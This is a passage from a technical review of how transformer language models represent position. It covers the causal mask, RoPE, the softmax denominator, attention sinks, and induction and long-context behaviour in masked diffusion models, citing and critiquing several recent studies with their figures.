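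The researchers didn't remove the mask from these three models, so their evidence that it causes the pattern is the resemblance to the simulation. Differences in content between the openings and middles of documents could also make scores vary with position. But those differences would already affect the first layer, whose queries and keys come directly from the words, so a pattern that starts only in the second layer fits the mask better. No one has tested whether the pattern changes the models' predictions, or makes them worse on long texts, as Kim and colleagues suspect.

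### The softmax denominator

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, propose two sources of absolute position in RoPE models. One is position-dependent content in the residual stream, which enters the queries and keys. The other is the softmax itself. Even if the scores depend only on distance, so that each is $f(i-j)$, the attention weights are

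$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{e^{f(0)} + e^{f(1)} + \cdots + e^{f(i)}},$$

counting positions from 0. The denominator has more terms at later positions. Suppose that scores fall by half a point per token of distance. The current token then gets a weight of 1 at position 0, 0.62 at position 1, 0.51 at position 2 and 0.46 at position 3, and the weight settles near 0.39. The change is fastest at the start of the text. If scores didn't fall with distance, the weight would keep shrinking as $1/(i+1)$, which is the quantity that the counting account uses.

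To measure the effect of absolute position, Ruscio and colleagues fit two regressions for each attention head. The first has one free parameter for every distance, so it can capture any purely relative pattern. The second also includes the positions $i$ and $j$. The measure is the increase in the share of variance explained:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{distance and position}} - R^2_{\text{distance only}}.$$

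Once the distance is known, $i$ determines $j$, so the second regression adds only one straight-line trend. The measure can miss curved relationships, including part of the one just described.

On 256-token Wikipedia passages, absolute position added an average of 1.4 percentage points of explained variance in Llama-3.2-3B, 1.5 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 1.8 in Mistral-7B. The largest increase for a single head was 24 points, in Mistral-7B. Random tokens gave about the same average as real text in Llama-3.2-1B, so the effect doesn't depend on how documents are organised.

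The researchers then removed the mask from the trained models without retraining them. This left 35 per cent of the effect in Llama, 12 per cent in Mistral and 9 per cent in Qwen. They attributed the part that disappeared to the softmax denominator and the rest to the residual stream. By this calculation, the mask accounts for 82 per cent of the effect in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 64 per cent in the 3- and 8-billion versions, while the total effect is about the same in all three.

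The effect is concentrated in the first 25 tokens. The table shows the average $\Delta R^2$ for queries in each range of positions, with and without the mask:

| Query positions | Llama, mask | Llama, no mask | Mistral, mask | Mistral, no mask | Qwen, mask | Qwen, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.313 | 0.161 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
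| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

### Scores or weights

It isn't clear whether the regression predicts the scores before the softmax or the weights after it. Ruscio and colleagues define it on the scores and describe their results as a property of the scores. But a softmax denominator can't change a score in its own layer. In the first layer, the scores come directly from the token embeddings and the rotations, so removing the mask should leave the whole effect in place. Yet they report that only about half survives in Mistral's first layer, between 50 and 70 per cent in every layer of Llama, and between 15 and 30 per cent in every layer of Qwen.

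These results would make sense if the regression used the attention weights, and part of the effect would then be arithmetic. The weights at each position add up to 1, so their average falls from 1 at the first position to 0.2 at the fifth and 0.04 at the twenty-fifth. This fall would show up in the regression even if no later layer used it.

The layer figures also conflict with the overall ones. The overall surviving share should be a weighted average of the shares in the separate layers, so it can't be lower than all of them. Yet Llama's share is 35 per cent overall and at least 50 per cent in every layer, while Qwen's is 9 per cent overall and at least 15 per cent in every layer. Mistral's layers average 66 per cent, but its overall share is 12 per cent. The two sets of figures must come from different data or different calculations. The layer figures would put the mask's share in the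 3-billion-parameter Llama model at 38 per cent instead of 64, so neither number is reliable.

### Removing the mask from a trained model

Even with consistent figures, the experiment couldn't cleanly divide the effect in two, because all three models were trained with a mask and removing it changes what every later layer receives. *LLM2Vec* (2024), which presents a method for turning causal models into text encoders, fed the same paragraph to several models with and without the mask and compared the internal vectors. The two sets of vectors had little similarity in almost any layer of LLaMA-2-7B but stayed very similar in all layers of Mistral-7B. The paper speculates that Mistral's pretraining included some bidirectional attention. Removing the mask may therefore be a fair test for Mistral and a poor one for Llama. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023),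 a query in a causal model never attends to a later key during training, so removing the mask also introduces relative positions that the model hasn't learned to handle.

Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that adding the two sources is an approximation. They check it by disabling RoPE in two ways, which they say have nearly identical effects, but in Qwen one raises $\Delta R^2$ by a factor of 3.2 and the other by 2.4. Both tests leave the mask in place, so they can't show whether its effect adds to that of the residual stream. In the table above, removing the mask slightly increases Llama's $\Delta R^2$ between positions 5 and 49, which would give the mask a negative share there. The differences are small enough to be noise, but the first five positions aren't representative.

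The two sources aren't independent. Kim and colleagues prove that the mask puts position information into the residual stream. Removing the mask from every layer also removes that contribution, so it eliminates the mask's total effect, direct and indirect, rather than only the denominator's effect.

The softmax denominator still varies with position when the mask is removed. Every query then sums over the same number of terms, but the terms differ because a query at the edge of the text has neighbours on only one side. If scores fall by 0.5 per token of distance in both directions, the current token gets a weight of 0.39 at the edge and 0.24 in the middle. This could account for some of the effect that remains near the start.

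A better test would be to run the model normally, save its queries and keys, and recalculate the attention weights in one layer with and without the mask. The activations would stay the same, so any difference would come from that layer's softmax.

### The first token and attention sinks

Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself. Ruscio and colleagues point out that its vector in every layer therefore depends only on the first token. In Llama and Mistral, that token is normally BOS, so later heads that attend to it receive the same signal in every text. In the middle layers, the BOS vector is also about 14 times as long as a typical one. Qwen doesn't add a BOS token automatically, so the signal varies with the first word.

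To test whether this signal explains the remaining position effect, the researchers replaced Llama's BOS embedding with that of a random token. $\Delta R^2$ in the first five positions fell by 40 per cent. But they ran this test without the mask, so the first position attended to the whole text and its vector no longer depended on the first token alone. The result shows that BOS matters in the unmasked model, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism they describe. Replacing the first position's vector in every layer raised $\Delta R^2$ by 28 per cent, which they attributed to variation introduced by the replacement itself.

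The importance of BOS may also explain why the models differ. Ruscio and colleagues attribute Qwen's low surviving share to its version of RoPE, and the growth of Mistral's share with depth to sliding-window attention. But Qwen also lacks a fixed first token like BOS, which would help position information survive without a mask. The texts here are at most 256 tokens long, so a sliding window of 256 tokens or more would have no effect on them.

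Experiments on attention sinks give stronger evidence that the mask marks the first position in RoPE models. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, count a position as a sink for a head if later queries give it an average weight above 0.3. On texts without a BOS token, they first rotated the first key as if it stood elsewhere in the text. In a separate test, they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, as the mask forces the first token to do. The table gives the percentage of heads for which each position was a sink:

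| Model | First token | First token, other rotation | Sixteenth token | Sixteenth token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1 | 92.7 | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2 | 91.3 | 0.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4 | 75.5 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 15.1 |

In four of the five models, changing the first key's rotation made almost no difference, while restricting an ordinary token to attend only to itself turned it into a sink for about half the heads or more. This restriction keeps the mask in place and alters attention at only one position, so it disturbs the model less than removing the mask everywhere. Kiya and colleagues think the token becomes a sink because its attention output comes from a single value instead of a mixture. When they repeated one token throughout a text, every position in Llama-3.2-3B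 developed the very large activations typical of the first, as expected if the model identifies the start of a text by the absence of mixing.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama models do this. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has a length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.66 eight tokens later and 0.59 at token 64, much as the shrinking-variance account predicts. Within two layers, feed-forward networks turn this difference into a large vector with a fixed direction. The paper also cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found that increasing the variance of an arbitrary token's attention output made that token a sink, but lengthening its vector did not. This is close to the intervention that the variance account lacks for NoPE models, though it concerns only the difference between the first position and the rest.

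These findings contradict Ruscio and colleagues' claim that sinks belong to a token rather than a position. When they moved BOS to position 8, the sink moved with it, but in Llama-3.2-1B position 0 kept an average weight of 0.59 in at least one head. They also report that a random word at position 0 suppressed the sink to a weight below 0.05. Peng and colleagues, however, removed BOS from the same model's input and still found sinks at the first position in 79 per cent of heads. The token account fits Mistral much better, since removing BOS reduced the share of heads with a sink at the first position from 87 to 2 per cent.

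The causal mask marks the first token, which gives a RoPE model a way to determine absolute position. RoPE makes a query's score against that token depend on the distance between them, which is the query's distance from the start of the text. None of these studies shows how much trained models rely on this combination of mask and RoPE when they predict text.

### Removing order on purpose

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, approached the question from the other side. They wanted a language model whose answer to a multiple-choice question wouldn't depend on the order of the options. They adapted Gemma 2B, which uses RoPE, and fine-tuned it separately for each combination of mask and encoding. In the versions with a bidirectional prompt, every prompt token can attend to the whole prompt, while the answer remains causal. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the possible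 orders and then in the worst order for each question:

| Prompt attention | Encoding | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | RoPE | 55.2 / 23.7 | 78.3 / 69.6 | 74.8 / 63.0 |
| Causal | None | 35.7 / 14.8 | 68.5 / 57.3 | 63.2 / 48.6 |
| Bidirectional | RoPE | 57.6 / 27.5 | 79.0 / 71.0 | 74.4 / 65.7 |
| Bidirectional | None | 32.1 / 32.1 | 49.1 / 49.1 | 51.0 / 51.0 |
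| Set-LLM | Set-LLM | 57.8 / 57.8 | 79.9 / 79.9 | 75.4 / 75.4 |

Removing either the mask or RoPE left the model sensitive to the order of the options. Removing both made the two scores equal but also reduced the prompt to a bag of words. Set-LLM restores the order within each option by numbering all the options from the same starting position. It also stops tokens in one option from attending to tokens in another. Without this second change, swapping "great" and "awful" between matching positions in two options would give the model the same words at the same positions, so its output couldn't depend on which city a person liked.

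In the intermediate versions without RoPE, replacing the causal mask in the prompt lowered average accuracy by 19 points on CommonsenseQA and 12 on SIQA. With RoPE, the same replacement changed accuracy by less than a point on both. On these tasks, RoPE makes the order information from the mask largely redundant.

This comparison is still indirect, because bidirectional attention also lets early words use later context, which could compensate for the loss of the mask's position signal. As with DroPE, every version also started from a model trained with both RoPE and a causal mask, and may not have adapted fully during light fine-tuning. On the fourth task, PIQA, the mask gives no benefit without RoPE (74.4 per cent for causal attention and 74.5 for bidirectional), so its advantage depends on how much a task requires word order.

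## How masked and diffusion models represent position

In a causal model, each position attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model doesn't need a position encoding to distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. A bidirectional model does need one, because each position attends to tokens on both sides.

### Distance without direction

Suppose a model's only position signal is a term $b(|i-j|)$ added to each attention score, so the signal depends on distance but not on direction. Write $B$ for the matrix of these terms and $J$ for the matrix that reverses the rows. Because reversal preserves every distance, $JBJ^\top = B$. The equivariance proof for models without encodings therefore still holds for reversal, and $f(JX) = J f(X)$ for any number of layers. Such a model makes the same prediction for the victim in "dog bites [MASK]" as for the biter in "[MASK] bites dog".

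In the corpus with 90 per cent "dog bites man" and 10 per cent "man bites dog", distance alone is enough to complete "dog [MASK] [MASK]", because "bites" is always one place from "dog" and "man" is always two. Distance doesn't help with "[MASK] bites [MASK]", where the lowest possible loss is the same as without any position encoding.

Learned absolute encodings remove the symmetry at the input, because positions 1 and 3 have different vectors. RoPE removes it inside the scores, but only with suitable query and key matrices. Take one pair of dimensions that turns by $\theta$ per token, a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, both of length 1, with an angle $\varphi$ from query to key before rotation. Their score is

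$$\cos\big(\varphi + (n-m)\theta\big) = \cos\varphi\,\cos\big((n-m)\theta\big) - \sin\varphi\,\sin\big((n-m)\theta\big).$$

The first term is the same for equal distances to the left and right, while the second changes sign. If $\varphi = 0$, the second term is zero and the pair's score depends only on distance. With $\theta = 1$ radian and $\varphi = 1$, the previous token scores cos 0 = 1, the current one cos 1 = 0.54 and the next one cos 2 = −0.42. With $\varphi = 0$, both neighbours score 0.54. A RoPE model can therefore learn a head that favours tokens on the left, tokens on the right or neither.

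A bidirectional version of ALiBi can distinguish earlier tokens from later ones if it has a separate slope for each direction. If all the content scores in "[MASK] bites [MASK]" are equal and both slopes are 1/4, each mask gives "bites" an attention weight of 0.33. Raising the slope for later tokens to 1 lowers the weight at the first mask to 0.24 and leaves it at 0.33 at the last, so the model can make different predictions for the two masks.

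Zhang (2026), in *Attention's Gravitational Field*, argues for separate coefficients for each direction because "beautiful" comes before the noun in "a beautiful girl" and after it in "the girl is beautiful". In a three-layer translation model, a version of ALiBi with learned slopes for each direction reached a validation accuracy of 70.48 per cent, compared with 70.59 per cent for sinusoidal encodings. Zhang reports significant gains from separating the directions, but all the ALiBi variants compared separate them.

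It isn't clear which version of ALiBi researchers have used in masked models. Haviv and colleagues don't specify one, and Ling and colleagues, who tested ALiBi in diffusion models, describe it only as a distance bias that differs between heads.

Early analyses of masked models focused on the position vectors that BERT and RoBERTa learn. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* found that a few entries in these models' internal vectors had extreme values throughout the network. It linked these values to the position vectors, and they disappeared in RoBERTa models trained without position vectors. Ravishankar and colleagues could still read a word's position from RoBERTa's final layer. These results show that position information persists through the network, but not how a model uses it to predict a masked word.

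### Copying from a matching passage

*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) traces one such use step by step in induction, where a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies what came next. If a text contains "dog bites man" and later "dog bites", induction predicts "man".

A causal model can do this with two layers. A head in the first layer copies each token's predecessor into the residual stream, so the vector at "man" records that "bites" came before it. A head in the second layer, at the later "bites", forms its query from that token, attends to the vector that records "bites" as its predecessor, and copies "man".

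A masked model can't begin that way. In "dog bites [MASK]", the model predicts the missing word from the [MASK] position. The [MASK] embedding is the same in every gap, so that embedding doesn't indicate which passage to look for. The model has to copy the neighbouring words to the [MASK] position before it can form a useful query, and it needs a position encoding to identify those neighbours.

Catruna and Radoi trained causal and masked diffusion models that differed only in their attention mask and training objective. They trained three copies of each model from different random seeds. The models had one, two or three attention layers, with 16 heads per layer and no feed-forward networks. The training data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web text, in sequences of 512 tokens.

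The test sequences consisted of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens. A few tokens were hidden in one copy, and the model could recover them only from the other. The induction score is the gain in the log-probability of the correct token compared with a sequence that doesn't repeat. In the forward test, the visible copy of the hidden token comes before it, and in the reverse test, it comes after.

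One-layer models scored close to zero. Models with two or three layers improved abruptly after about 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, and the diffusion models did so sooner than the causal ones. The two-layer diffusion models finished with gains of 4.13 nats in the forward test and 4.07 in the reverse test. A gain of 4.1 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 60. The causal models weren't tested in reverse because they can't attend to later tokens.

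The diffusion model does worse than the causal model when only the left context is visible. When the researchers hid the four tokens to the right of the gap and kept the four to its left visible, the two-layer diffusion model scored 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the causal model. With all eight tokens visible, the diffusion model scored 4.39, close to the sum of its scores with only one side visible. Its advantage therefore comes from having two sides to match. The lower one-sided score may reflect the extra step of building the query, and the diffusion model also has to divide its heads between the two sides.

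### Heads for the previous and next token

To find the heads responsible, Catruna and Radoi replaced each head's output with its average over sequences without repetition and measured the score again. In every diffusion model they examined, one first-layer head that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the next token mattered far more than the rest. The table gives scores in nats for six models, and the drop caused by disabling each of these heads:

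| Model | Forward | Reverse | Drop without previous-token head | Drop without next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, A | 3.59 | 3.70 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| 2 layers, B | 3.54 | 3.82 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| 2 layers, C | 3.88 | 3.84 | 2.47 | 1.88 |
| 3 layers, A | 4.73 | 4.85 | 3.02 | 3.30 |
| 3 layers, B | 4.67 | 4.67 | 3.30 | 2.57 |
| 3 layers, C | 4.51 | 4.48 | 3.00 | 2.16 |

The researchers removed normalisation from these versions to separate the contributions to each attention score, so the scores differ slightly from those above. In several models the two drops add up to more than the whole score, because each disrupts the same copying step in the next layer.

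Four or five second-layer heads perform that step. From a [MASK] position, each gives 25 to 70 per cent of its attention to the matching answer, while the next-highest head gives about 3 per cent. The researchers divided these attention scores into the parts contributed by the token embedding, the position embedding and each first-layer head. The largest part, 2.7 to 8.3 points, came from matching neighbour information at the [MASK] position with neighbour information at the answer. Every other part, including those directly involving the position embedding, stayed below 2.4 points. Position therefore matters mostly in the first layer, where the model uses it to identify neighbours. The second layer matches passages by their words, which helps to explain why copying works equally well from earlier and later text.

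Once a head attends to the answer token, its value and output matrices tend to raise that token's probability at the gap. In one representative head, the copied token became the top prediction for about a fifth of the vocabulary.

A conflict test shows that context on either side of a gap can influence the prediction. For a gap between X and Y, the researchers supplied one passage that matched only X and supported answer A, and another that matched only Y and supported answer B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability: the log-probability of A minus that of B was between −0.01 and 0.32 nats. When both passages supported A, the difference was 2.1 to 2.8 nats. Disabling the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and disabling the next-token head shifted it towards A.

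The models also use the tokens two places away. The score rose from 2.28 nats when one neighbour on each side matched the source to 4.29 when two did, and longer matches added almost nothing.

The separate heads for the previous and next token are better evidence that these models represent direction than the similar scores in the forward and reverse tests. The scores alone don't show that the model distinguishes left from right, because a head that attended equally to both neighbours would also work on these sequences, where the same unordered pair of random tokens would rarely occur twice. Such a head would fail on a text that contained both "dog bites man" and "man sees dog", where the middle word depends on which noun comes first.

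### Counting the hidden tokens

Diffusion models can compute some properties of their input without using positions. Catruna and Radoi's models receive no signal of how far generation has progressed, but they compute it from the fraction of tokens still hidden. A linear probe on a single position's vector couldn't predict this fraction from the token embeddings, but after the first attention layer it explained 82 to 91 per cent of the fraction's variance, at both hidden and visible positions.

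Reordering a text doesn't change the fraction of its tokens that are hidden, so a bidirectional NoPE model could compute this fraction too. One head would be enough if it attended evenly to the whole text and its values were 1 for [MASK] and 0 for everything else. For "[MASK] bites [MASK]", it would output 2/3 at every position. Under a causal mask, it would output 1, 1/2 and 2/3, so its output would also depend on position.

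The models appear to use this information. Hiding more of the distant tokens, without changing the visible words around a gap, raised the prediction's entropy by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. That alone is weak evidence, because the extra masks also remove words that might have helped. In a second test, the researchers changed only the part of one vector that encodes the hidden fraction, setting it to its value in a heavily masked text. This reproduced 13 to 88 per cent of the rise in entropy, about 40 per cent on average, while a random change of the same size had little effect.

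Copying hardly depends on the fraction of tokens masked. With the two tokens on each side of the gap visible, the induction score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71 nats, as masking reached 90 per cent. When the nearby tokens were hidden, the score fell to about 0.5 nats.

Catruna and Radoi caution that larger models with feed-forward networks may work differently, and that random tokens don't show how a model learns from ordinary text. Diffusion models that replace words with random words instead of [MASK] may not need the same first step. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) describes another possible exception, Dream-7B, which started as a causal model and still predicts each token from the position before it. If the word there is visible, Dream could form its query from it, as a causal model does.

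### Attention sinks that move during generation

In causal models, the first token usually acts as an attention sink because the mask lets it attend only to itself. A diffusion model has no such position, so it has no comparable marker for the start of a text. Rulli and colleagues found sinks in LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and the multimodal MMaDA-8B, but those in the first two models often move between generation steps.

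Which tokens become sinks depends on the model. LLaDA's sinks form on punctuation, spaces and end-of-text tokens. Dream's sinks often start at the rightmost [MASK] token and move left as the text fills in, regardless of which tokens are there. Rulli and colleagues attribute this positional pattern to Dream's origins as a causal model. MMaDA began as LLaDA and was then trained on images as well as text, but its sinks mostly stay in place, so the attention pattern alone doesn't determine whether sinks move.

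Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the same movement "attention floating" in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*. In one example, the main sink in the first layer was near position 17 until step 14, then near position 34, and after step 26 near position 46. Newlines made up 61 per cent of the sinks they detected, end-of-text tokens 29 per cent, and [MASK] tokens only 2 per cent. Newlines and end-of-text tokens mark boundaries in the text, so attention to them may help a model track the text's layout, but neither study tests this.

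Attention sinks may move partly because of the sampling procedure. LLaDA fills in blocks from left to right, and Rulli and colleagues found that its sinks tend to shift right as it completes more blocks. Running the same model with a different block order would show how much of this shift depends on the sampling procedure.

Dai and colleagues also examined whether sinks score highly because of the lengths of the query and key vectors or the angle between them. In the middle layers, both length and direction raised the sinks' scores. After about layer 20, their lengths were below average and only direction raised their scores. Heads that retrieve relevant facts from the context were concentrated in the middle and later layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that earlier layers establish the structure of the text and later ones deal more with its content.

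They credit this arrangement with making diffusion models less sensitive to where information appears. When they moved the one relevant document among several irrelevant ones, causal models did best with it near either end and worst with it in the middle, while diffusion models varied much less. Supplying retrieved documents also raised average scores on question-answering tasks by more in the diffusion models:

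| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (causal) | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Qwen (causal) | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| Dream (diffusion) | 26.2 | 39.4 |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 22.5 | 48.2 |

The weaker effect of document position fits the evidence that a causal mask gives early tokens more influence. But the models also differ in training data and objective, and nobody fixed the sinks in place to test whether the benefit disappeared. Comparing Dream with Qwen is the closest to a controlled comparison, because Dream started from a Qwen model. With documents, Dream scored only 1.7 points above Qwen, and most of the average advantage comes from LLaDA.

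Two other results suggest that moving sinks aren't essential. Rulli and colleagues stopped the diffusion models from attending to their sinks and saw only minor losses, whereas this kind of intervention severely damages causal models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) replaced the moving sink with an added token that acts as a sink regardless of its position in the text, and reports consistent improvements. It hypothesizes that unstable sinks make generation less stable, which is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' view that the movement is useful.

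### Retraining a causal model for diffusion

Dream began as a causal model, so comparing it with its predecessor shows which internal computations remained after the change to masked diffusion. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. For each task, they identified the 1,000 connections between components that most affected the answer, then calculated the average layer in which this influence was concentrated.

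On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the average layer fell from 16.5 to 4.8 in the first pair and from 17.1 to 5.3 in the second. It also fell when the model filled in a missing phrase, from 13.7 to 3.8 and from 13.1 to 3.9. The model can solve the other two tasks from left to right. The average rose by 2.9 and 1.6 layers for identifying which of two people received something, but fell by 4.3 and 5.6 layers for choosing a year later than a given one, so the direction of the shift doesn't fully separate the two types of task.

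Retraining thus changed where the models did their computation, most of all on tasks with constraints that span the whole text. Kong and colleagues warn that the objective, the data and the way of generating text all changed together, so they can't attribute the shift to any one change. They also analysed only examples that both models in a pair got right, which were about 20 per cent of the Countdown problems.

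### The range of distances seen in training

Removing the causal mask also changes which relative positions a RoPE model learns from. A causal model trained on sequences of $T$ tokens attends to keys from 0 to $T-1$ places to the left, while a bidirectional model also attends to keys up to $T-1$ places to the right. *LongLLaDA* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares LLaDA, trained on 4,096-token sequences, with LLaMA3, trained on 8,192-token sequences. LLaDA's relative positions run from −4,095 to 4,095 and LLaMA3's from 0 to 8,191, so the ranges are almost equally wide.

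The models fail differently on longer texts. LLaMA3 retrieved a hidden fact perfectly up to 8,000 tokens and never beyond. LLaDA was perfect up to 4,000 tokens, and in texts of up to 24,000 it could still retrieve facts from the nearest 4,000. Its perplexity also stayed stable where LLaMA3's rose sharply. The table gives average scores on RULER, a set of tests that includes retrieval, tracing variables and answering questions:

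| Model | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 89.1 | 49.8 | 19.5 |
| LLaDA-8B, RoPE base × 14 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 72.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, RoPE base × 31 | 92.7 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 94.4 | 92.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, RoPE base × 4 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 88.1 |

Liu and colleagues explain the difference through the sine and cosine in RoPE. Since $\sin(-x) = -\sin x$, negative distances expose the model to sine values that a causal model trained at the same length would miss, which makes longer texts more familiar. But $\cos(-x) = \cos x$, so negative distances add no new cosine values. They argue this is why LLaDA can't retrieve facts from further away than its training length.

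A pair of dimensions that makes half a turn in 4,096 tokens covers only half the circle in causal training. In bidirectional training it covers the whole circle, so longer distances produce no new angles. But a full turn takes 8,192 tokens, so a key 5,000 places to the left has the same rotation as one 3,192 places to the right. The angle is familiar from training, but it suggests the wrong position for the more distant key. A model could therefore keep predicting fluently but fail to find distant facts.

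This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaDA and LLaMA3 cover a full turn in the same number of RoPE pairs. LLaDA has 64 pairs per head and a base of 500,000, instead of the original 10,000. Within 4,096 tokens, 32 of the pairs complete a full turn, and counting both directions raises the number to 35. LLaMA3 has the same base, and its one-sided range of 8,192 distances also gives 35. Something else must contribute to the difference between the two models, such as the behavior of the slower pairs or the training objective. A cleaner test would train the same architecture on sequences of the same length with and without the causal mask.

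Slowing the rotations, as RoPE-NTK does in causal models, also works for LLaDA. For a target length of $t$ tokens, Liu and colleagues multiply the RoPE base by

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{500{,}000}\left(\frac{t}{2\pi}\right)^2,$$

rounded up. (Their printed formula divides by 10,000, but their factors match a division by LLaDA's own base.) This gives 4 for 8K tokens, 14 for 16K, 31 for 24K and 55 for 32K. Retrieval was nearly perfect at the first two lengths, became unreliable in the middle of the text at 24K, and couldn't be extended to 32K.

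*UltraLLaDA* (2025) objects that this calculation takes the training length from causal models and ignores the wider range that bidirectional attention covers. It proposes a scaling rule for diffusion models and combines it with further training on long texts to reach a context length of 128,000 tokens.

### Encoding which positions are visible

RoPE gives two positions the same rotation throughout generation, even though the words around them change from hidden to visible. MDLMPE's visibility signal supplies this missing information. For each position $i$ and each rotary speed $\omega_f$, it computes

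$$u_{i,f} = \sum_t w_{i,t}\, b_t\, \frac{1+\sin(t\omega_f)}{2},$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weights $w_{i,t}$ follow a bell curve centred on $i$. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the curve has a standard deviation of 48 and stops 192 places away on each side.

The model adds a small learned projection of these sums to each token's embedding. It also combines the sums for each query and key to adjust the angle between them by at most 0.25 radians in about half of the rotary pairs. An adjustment of 0.25 radians is equivalent to moving the key by a quarter of a place in the fastest pair, and by 25 places in a pair that turns 0.01 radians per token.

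Ling and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on two instruction datasets, with and without MDLMPE, and tested each version on eight benchmarks. MDLMPE improved the score in 22 of the 32 comparisons, and the average gain over all 32 was 0.8 points. Training from scratch gave less consistent results. On Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, MDLMPE lowered the perplexity of the 100-million-parameter Dream model from 97.1 to 81.2 but raised that of the LLaDA version from 144.6 to 170.2. These changes are both about 0.17 nats but in opposite directions, so it is hard to judge the method from one training run of each model.

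An ablation on LLaDA shows where the gain arises. The table gives perplexity after fine-tuning on 50,000 examples:

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| RoPE alone | 17.24 |
| Angle adjustments from visibility alone | 17.67 |
| With bell-curve weights | 16.88 |
| With the sine terms as well | 17.05 |
| With the addition to the embeddings as well | 16.13 |

Adjusting the angles takes the most compute, but once the sine terms are included, it lowers the loss by only 0.01 nats compared with RoPE. Adding the sums to the embeddings lowers the loss by another 0.06 nats.

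That larger gain may not come from information about which tokens are visible. The sine terms depend on the absolute position $t$, so when every token is visible, $u_i$ is a smoothed version of a sinusoidal position vector. MDLMPE therefore gives a RoPE model an absolute encoding as well as the visibility information. Setting every $b_t$ to 1 would remove the visibility information and keep the absolute encoding, but none of the ablations does this. Catruna and Radoi's results also suggest that diffusion models can compute some of the visibility information without MDLMPE, since theirs computed the fraction of hidden tokens in a single attention layer.
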